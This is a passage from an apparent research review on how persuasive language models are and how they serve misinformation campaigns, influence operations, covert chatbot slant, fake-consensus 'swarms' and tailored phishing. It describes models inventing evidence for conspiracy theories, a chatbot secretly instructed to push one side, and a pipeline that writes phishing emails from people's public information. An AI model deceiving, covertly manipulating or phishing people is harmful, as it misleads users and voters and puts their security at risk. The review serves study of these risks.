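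Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of factual claims, true or false, in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested, and for 75 per cent among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

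The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but did not directly control the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change a message's length and tone, which could account for some of the effect. The correlation between density and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, with a wide margin of error (0.09 to 0.99).

### Why more claims meant more false ones

The checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims as more accurate than not, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

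The researchers found that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, up from 5.6, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, up from 16 per cent. They therefore made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

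A model that has to produce many claims may run out of well-supported ones, which would explain these figures more simply than the idea that falsehoods persuade better than truths. Suppose that every claim adds 0.3 points, whether it is true or false. One chatbot makes 10 claims, nine of them true, and another makes 25, of which 17 are true. The second is less accurate, at 68 per cent instead of 90, but it is 4.5 points more persuasive because it makes 15 more claims.

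Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive by telling one to make up information. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a more informative comparison across all the versions, those with more false claims were no more persuasive for a given total number of claims.

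False claims may still be as persuasive as true ones. If so, a dishonest campaigner with a weak case has an advantage, because they can keep inventing evidence after the true evidence runs out.

### Arguing for wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares persuasion toward true and false answers. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Their partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

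| Share of questions on which quiz takers chose the persuader's answer | Claude | Paid people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 89% | 85% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

Arguments for right answers were much more persuasive than arguments for wrong ones, as one would expect when quiz takers already know some of the answers. Claude's lead over people was bigger when arguing for wrong answers, perhaps partly because people arguing for right answers succeeded so often that Claude had little room to do better.

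### Promoting conspiracy theories

Truth had less of an advantage when people were unsure to begin with. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. A model then argued either for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers checked the theories and classed 91 per cent as false and 2 per cent as true.

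| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

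Except in the third row, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Most models raised belief about as much as they lowered it, with no consistent advantage for either side. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, yet the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Gemini or Grok. This also suggests that falsehood is not what makes an argument persuasive.

Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

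GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, but an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds. In about 15 per cent of conversations with that instruction, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64 per cent as effective as the standard version. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

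A chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims. For example, it can make an unrelated accusation sound plausible by mentioning that the CIA ran secret drug experiments on people in the 1950s. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. It probably explains much of the 4.6-point rise that remained, and checking each claim separately would not detect it.

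The new beliefs were easy to reverse. Another chatbot rebutted the false claims straight afterwards, and in the first experiment belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers had also just told participants that the AI had probably misled them, which a propagandist would not do.

Participants were more cautious about what they would share, which the study tested with mock posts. With the four newest models, the proportion willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was clear. The study shows that many models can spread a false belief about as well as they can correct one, but it had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show that models spread false beliefs better than people do.

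### Against debaters and canvassers

The value of comparing AI with human persuaders depends on which humans are chosen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited some unusually strong persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI.

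The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI had an average persuasive effect of about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
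|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

No individual debater, tournament performer or ordinary worker had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

How much AI amplifies persuasion depends on whom it replaces. On these figures, switching to AI would nearly triple the effect per conversation for an influence operation that employed ordinary workers, and multiply it by about 1.6 for one that could hire champion debaters. Both gains are small compared with the increase in the number of conversations one operator could run.

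The fourth experiment measured real donations. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. With the margin of error, the canvassers' effect ranges from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the threefold ratio is rough, but the AI clearly raised more.

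### Slowing the AI down

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters, who returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards. Their own improvement of 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

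The other approach was to hold the AI to roughly the speed and message length of the debaters before coaching:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 second | |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were tied, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The slowed AI used the same models for the same task as the unrestricted AI, and participants were randomly assigned to it, so the restriction caused it to lose its advantage. This is the most direct evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available rather than from better judgement about what to write.

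The restriction changed both message length and reply delay, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Length seems the more likely cause. The number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the largest drops in participants' ratings were for the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned. An instant reply also has limited value if it takes more than a minute to read. But a wait of a minute and a half could let people's attention drift or give them time to think of objections. An experiment with long, slow messages and short, fast ones would separate the two effects.

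The tie also counts slightly against the theory that density alone explains persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 and kept people talking for longer, but was no more persuasive. The number of claims still predicted persuasiveness very well across all the human and AI groups, but the debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim.

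Part of the AI's lead may also come from the rules, which made people compose every message on the spot. Nobody could paste text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared argument full of facts.

The experiment also concerns speed only within a conversation, not how soon a false story appears after an event. Even a slowed AI could hold many conversations at once, and each would be about as persuasive as one with a champion debater.

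Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. They could in principle inspect the reasons they were given, but few people can check dozens of claims in a fast conversation.

### Campaign advertisements and differences between models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) uses political campaign advertisements as its human baseline because most campaigns reach voters through them. The researchers ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The main measure was the share of people who took the persuader's side, so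 the results aren't comparable with those on a 0-to-100 scale.

On college fees, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 14. On the minimum wage, AI increased opposition by 14 points. The video for that issue failed to display, so the researchers put its effect at about 6 points by adjusting an estimate from an earlier experiment.

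People spent more time with the chatbot than with the videos, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The result shows that a chat with AI is more persuasive than a short advertisement, which is useful for a campaign choosing between them, but it doesn't show that AI writes better arguments than people.

In the second experiment, the average effect was 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 for GPT-5, 15 for Gemini 3 and 12 for Grok 4. The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok last on average in the first experiment, which used mostly older models.

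Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction to use facts and evidence, and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude's effect from 17 to 20 points and Grok's from 10 to 14, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. When they had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, the use of sources and numbers had no clear relationship with persuasion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a politician, had the strongest relationship. But a chatbot may suggest this because the person already seems to agree, so the correlation doesn't show that calls to action persuade people.

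Information density therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular instruction will affect a particular model's persuasiveness, though it explains AI's lead over the debaters better than anything else the researchers tested. The evidence for it comes from British participants and hundreds of issues, while this experiment covered two American issues.

### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used models to ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 20 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst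 for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing opinions and gaining signatures involve different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and the signatures it produced. Still, a chatbot's effect on opinion is not a safe guide to how many people it will get to act.

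### Paid participants and fading effects

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid online volunteers, who may read more carefully than others or give the answer they think the researchers want. This influences the size of the measured effects more than the comparison between AI and people, since both were tested on the same kind of participant. But if inattentive people skip long messages, AI could lose some of its lead outside a study.

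Persuasion also depended on people having the conversation. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the single assigned conversation moved opinion by 21 points, while a chatbot that quietly argued its case whenever the subject came up moved it by only 1 point in eight weeks of ordinary use.

All the live comparisons between AI and people used text, which favors AI. The human debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. People speak several times faster, so speech would narrow the gap in how much each side says, and a doorstep canvasser can also use tone and expression. Participants also didn't know their persuaders, so the results don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

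The effects faded with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the comparison with debaters were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their political opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus, and found no remaining effect of either kind of conversation on how much they gave.

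The AI's lead over people was therefore 1.5 points by then. That is some evidence that participants were not only trying to please the researchers, but it is a small effect for a 14-minute conversation. A campaign could hold its conversations just before a vote or repeat them, though repetition may not work if people discover that the chatbot is unreliable. In the quiz experiment, where Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time, its influence declined as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

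## From persuasive text to influence on the public

People in persuasion experiments talk to a chatbot because researchers pay them to. A propagandist has to find an audience first, and people who change their minds may still do nothing about it. The fear that chatbots will flood the public with misinformation and change how people vote rests on four premises:

1. Chatbots increase the supply of misleading content.
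2. A larger supply means that people see more of it.
3. Seeing it changes their beliefs.
4. Changed beliefs change their behaviour.

### A Russian-linked site adopts a language model

There is good evidence for the increase in supply. DC Weekly, a website with invented journalists, posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had started using OpenAI's GPT-3 that September and sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one about an article that "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government".

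*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose 2.4-fold, even compared with the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers then had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten older and ten newer ones. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no clear difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible whether the articles were older or newer. Other changes at the site may have contributed to the higher output, but the quality of the articles does not seem to have suffered.

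Before they used a language model, the site's operators copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. This took very little work, but it limited them to sources that already had the slant they wanted, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. With a model, they could translate Russian state media and rewrite Fox News articles to fit that slant. The site began to cover a wider range of topics, which probably made it look more like a real newspaper.

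However, the site's greatest successes came from carefully invented stories rather than volume. It helped to spread more than a dozen of them, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make such stories look credible.

### Demand and attention

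In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that if chatbots increase the supply of misinformation, people will consume little more of it, partly because their reading time is limited. A larger supply could raise consumption only if misinformation were scarce or many people wanted more than they could find. But misinformation is already plentiful and free, and the average internet user still consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. They tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they care more about the overall story than about any particular claim, so existing material meets their needs.

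Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election. At its peak, its 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Such a figure can include people who scrolled past a single post. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content on that platform, and that researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

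The 2023 essay also doubted that AI would make misinformation much more persuasive. That doubt looks weaker now, given how chatbots have since performed against human persuaders. In September 2026 Simon accepted that AI can persuade people, but called this the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an established opinion is harder still.

The argument about demand is strongest for content that people have to seek out, such as articles on an obscure website. It is weaker for text messages, replies under popular posts, and chatbots that people already use for other things, because these can reach people who weren't looking for political content.

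### The cost of a vote

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 (less than 1%) sent at least two, the minimum for anything like a real conversation.

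In their survey experiment on immigration, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a human advocate were about equally persuasive. Each raised support for a policy by around 13 percentage points at first and 5 points about a month later. Chen and colleagues used the lasting effect to estimate what a campaign would pay for each additional vote:

cost per vote = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance of gaining that person's vote

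| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed chance of gaining a vote | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users found through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, users found through Meta and paid $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid members of a survey website | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Even a free model would lower the cost per vote by only $1, because nearly all the money is spent on recruiting people to talk to it.

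The chatbot looks cheaper than the video mainly because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect would remain outside an experiment, where people can ignore it. The typical answer was 14 per cent, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1 per cent. At 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per vote. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment. This is probably too generous, since the people who came through Meta engaged with it less than the paid survey participants did. Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the chatbot's cost per vote, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that chatbots are cheaper.

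Reaching large numbers of people is also difficult. If the paid advertisement reached 130 million American adults, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is 4.4 votes for every 10,000 people who see the advertisement, compared with 5 for the YouTube video under the original assumptions. The chatbot is far more persuasive per person, but so few people talk to it that this advantage disappears.

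### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns can also use chatbots to contact voters directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes several campaigns that used them to hold text conversations with voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning in West Virginia, used them even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

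*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that reported replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted, of whom 10 to 20 per cent stayed engaged for an hour or more. If it texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply and between 170 and 340 would stay that long. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as those in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the campaign would gain about 85 votes.

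NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting industry expect chatbots to revolutionise campaigning because they can answer voters' questions. Others in the industry think political texts are annoying and that AI won't change this.

Voters may also dislike the idea of hearing from a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign contact rather than real messages. People found contact from a chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. It did not clearly make them less willing to take part, so some people may disapprove of a chatbot and still reply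 to it. But if the law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, more voters will have the chance to react this way.

### How AI-generated posts spread on X

Some data from social media suggest that AI-generated content gains extra attention. On X, users can attach explanatory notes to misleading posts through Community Notes. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts from 2023 to early 2025 with notes that other users had rated helpful. About 7.3 per cent contained AI-generated content, usually an image or video. These posts received 40 per cent more views on average than the other misleading posts, so they accounted for about 10 per cent of all views in the sample. Adjusting for topic, account size and other differences reduced the advantage to 12 per cent.

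Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, extended the record to January 2026. In their data on misleading images and videos, they counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 per cent for the month. They then calculated:

virality share = AI-generated share of viral posts ÷ AI-generated share of all posts

The average was 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos, so AI-generated material appeared among viral posts more often than expected from its overall share. The number of such posts also tended to rise sharply when companies released new image and video generators.

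Even so, AI generated only 16 per cent of the images and 13 per cent of the videos. Another 60 per cent of the images and 76 per cent of the videos were real but had misleading captions. Anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph in seconds without AI, which sets a high baseline for judging how much AI adds.

More views don't necessarily mean that more people were deceived. In the data collected by Drolsbach and colleagues, AI-generated posts were nearly twice as likely as other misleading posts to be about entertainment. A language model rated 77 per cent of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 62 per cent of the others. The studies also can't show whether AI increased the total views misinformation received, since a generated picture may replace a miscaptioned one. But both studies miss posts that nobody flagged, and well-written AI text could easily pass as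 human.

### What OpenAI found when it banned influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups it caught using its models for covert influence. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above two. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts so that people would seem to be responding. OpenAI later gave the lowest rating to a China-linked group it named "Tech and Tariffs", which had stayed on one platform.

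In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content was apparently not the decisive factor in how much engagement posts received, and that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more. This fits the argument that attention is the main limit, and some operators seem to have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that tried to use someone else's existing audience by inventing American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

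The same accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Models can therefore help with distribution as well as writing, though that doesn't guarantee an audience. Other accounts try to appear authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute.

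These reports can't establish how effective influence operations are in general. OpenAI sees only the groups it catches using its models, and the most successful ones may be better at hiding. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models for different tasks, so possibly no single company sees the whole operation. Also, the Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads rather than how many people believe it.

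### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach its users without paying for their attention. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could do something similar more subtly, for instance by slipping one side of a political argument into ordinary conversations.

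Velez and colleagues tested this with their own chatbot and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against those participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

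The covert eight-week effect on support for a basic income of $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The open conversation's effect was 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did detect a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

To make exposure easy, the researchers had paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chosen a topic related to jobs and money, which people discuss more often than abortion or immigration. But after five weeks, only a third of the participants with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy. By the end, 40 per cent had never encountered the topic, and the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

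Limited exposure explains only part of the weak result. The covert instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so:

effect on those who encountered it = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Even when people saw the argument, the open conversation was about five times as effective as the covert chatbot, so lack of exposure accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey.

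A more forceful chatbot would probably be more persuasive, but its attempts to persuade would also be easier to notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The same researchers also found that a hidden slant works better when people are already discussing the subject. In an earlier test, they paid participants to talk to a chatbot about social media and secretly instructed some of the chatbots to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained after three weeks. A biased chatbot could therefore have more influence on people who ask it about politics than the main result suggests. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which elections or voting came up in only about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with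 Claude in late September 2026, but on a service with many millions of users, that could still be a large number.

### Faking a consensus

A post without a good argument may still influence people by making an opinion look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about "AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier exchanges and work towards a shared goal. With little human supervision, these accounts could vary their language, respond to other users and adjust their messages based on what gets a reaction.

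People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. This is reasonable when the others made up their minds independently, but a thousand accounts run by one operator represent only one opinion. Repetition can also make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that influence campaigns already exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts. Identical messages are fairly easy to detect, but a model can reword each one.

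Suppose 100 residents comment on a proposed housing development, with 60 against it and 40 in favour. If one person adds 50 fake supporters, 60 per cent of the comments are now in favour. None of the fake comments has to persuade anyone on its own, and residents don't have to seek out propaganda. The fake accounts could also like each other's comments so that the website shows them to more people. This is the best answer to the argument that more content has no effect, because people can be misled about public opinion by the number of comments alone.

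But the same 50 comments would make no difference in a discussion with 100,000 participants, and platforms can look for accounts that behave alike. Tadepalli describes how the Midas Project, a watchdog, uncovered a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that their posts persuaded anyone. He may be right, but a fair test would also measure whether the posts made people overestimate support for that position.

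Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and models to share the work at first, with people supplying established accounts, local knowledge and judgement while models write, translate and maintain the personas.

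### From beliefs to votes

Experiments have shown that chatbots can get people to sign petitions and donate money, but their influence on elections is harder to find. AI-generated fakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Research by Stockwell, quoted in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, found that most exposure to such content reinforced beliefs voters already held. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, likewise called fears about AI in elections overblown.

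Reinforcement can still affect behaviour. In the petition experiment described earlier, most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A message that changes nobody's opinion might similarly get supporters to vote, donate or harass an opponent.

In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this but lost heavily. Polls had also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli takes this as evidence against strong AI persuasion, since effective advertisements should have helped Republicans beat their polls.

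That is only weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. An AI-generated advertisement is also very different from the long conversations that work best in experiments. The result makes a very large effect less likely, but it can't rule out a small one. The 57,000 votes in Chen and colleagues' calculation would be 0.04 per cent of the 130 million adults who saw the advertisement, far too few to show up in a national poll. But a much smaller number could decide a close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

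### Where supply could still be the limit

Most of the evidence that attention is the main limit comes from wealthy democracies with plenty of news and plenty of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that AI could do more harm elsewhere. Additional content is most likely to matter where there is little already.

A small language offers limited protection against foreign propaganda. A foreign propagandist used to need a fluent writer for each language, but a model can now provide at least a rough translation. Models do perform worse in many African languages than in English, and they make cultural mistakes that can give a fake persona away. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that the same weakness affects the tools that moderators and fact-checkers use. Attackers can also hire local people or switch to a more widely spoken language.

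Small online communities are also easier to flood with fake accounts. One snapshot of Twitter contained 56,505 Malian accounts. Adding 5,000 convincing fakes would make about one account in 12 false, while the same number would be a tiny share of American accounts. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many people a campaign can reach directly. But those who are online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, who may pass on what they read, either on the radio or in person. Their listeners cannot see that the original account looked suspicious.

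Ethiopia's government organises paid activists and influencers to promote its message, and supporters have shared AI-generated videos and music about the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea. These networks already have audiences, so they can use a larger supply of content immediately. A foreign group starting with no followers would gain less from the same AI model.

Local elections may be vulnerable for similar reasons. A council race may attract only a few dozen posts and have no regular reporter, so a handful of fake residents could dominate the discussion. This is a prediction, since the main persuasion studies cover national issues.

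Chatbots can also help poorly funded groups, which can't afford 400 writers as the Internet Research Agency could. Experiments described by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues show that small models running on ordinary computers can write short political posts in the voice of different personas. This makes posts cheaper to produce but doesn't make it cheaper to find readers. Groups that have an audience but few writers, such as the administrators of a busy neighbourhood chat group, are therefore likely to gain the most. Honest campaigns with few volunteers can also benefit, since a chatbot lets them answer more voters.

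## Generated phishing messages compared with human-written ones

Chatbots could make phishing more harmful in two ways. They might write better messages than people do. Or their messages might be no better, but they could tailor one to everyone on a fraudster's email list, when a human writer would have time for only a few people. A claim that AI now outperforms human phishers could refer to either advantage.

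### A test on university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security 2026) tested both possibilities on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's compulsory security training. A week before the experiment began, the staff received advice on spotting phishing and instructions to delete anything suspicious. Anyone who clicked a phishing link saw a page explaining the exercise.

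The researchers found public information about 4,010 of the employees. For most of them, software summarised the information and wrote an email to suit their work, such as an invitation to a conference or seminar. The software ran small open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, on a single graphics processor. The researchers assumed that a criminal would avoid commercial chatbots for secrecy.

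For another 100 people, a senior security researcher wrote the emails by hand, with the same kind of information and the same choice of fake senders. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password notice adapted from the university's earlier training exercises or a survey invitation that the research team picked from three GPT-4o drafts.

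| Email | Sent | Arrived | Clicks | Clicks as share of sent | Clicks as share of arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, generated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, generated | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The click rates in the paper are 10.0, 24.2, 3.7 and 4.1 per cent, but they are drawn from both of the last two columns. The rate for tailored generated emails is a share of the emails sent, while the other three are shares of the emails that arrived. Using the same base for all four makes the tailored generated emails look slightly more effective.

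The models did not write better emails than people. The two generic emails did about equally well, and the expert's tailored emails drew clicks more than twice as often as the generated ones. The expert's rate is uncertain because it comes from so few emails, but even the low end of its plausible range, about 17 per cent, is well above 10.4 per cent.

The large numbers make the generic comparison look stronger than it is. It involves only one email of each kind, so any difference in results could be due to the topic (a password notice or a survey invitation) as much as to whether a person or a model wrote the email. Staff had also seen similar password notices before, and 5 to 7 per cent of staff had clicked in the 2024 exercises.

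### How much tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate. However, everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most of those who received a generic one had none. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much email they get from strangers.

The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people about whom public information was available, which allows a fairer comparison. Of the emails that arrived, 6.8 per cent of the generated ones and 4.9 per cent of the human-written ones drew a click, or 5.9 per cent combined. Tailoring raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that combined figure, which is still a large gain for roughly three cents an email but well short of triple.

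The benefit also varied with how much the software found out about each person:

| Public information | Clicks on tailored generated emails | Clicks on generic emails of either kind |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The people with the most information online clicked least, although a long public record might be expected to make them easier to deceive. They don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, but tailoring the emails had almost no effect on how often they clicked.

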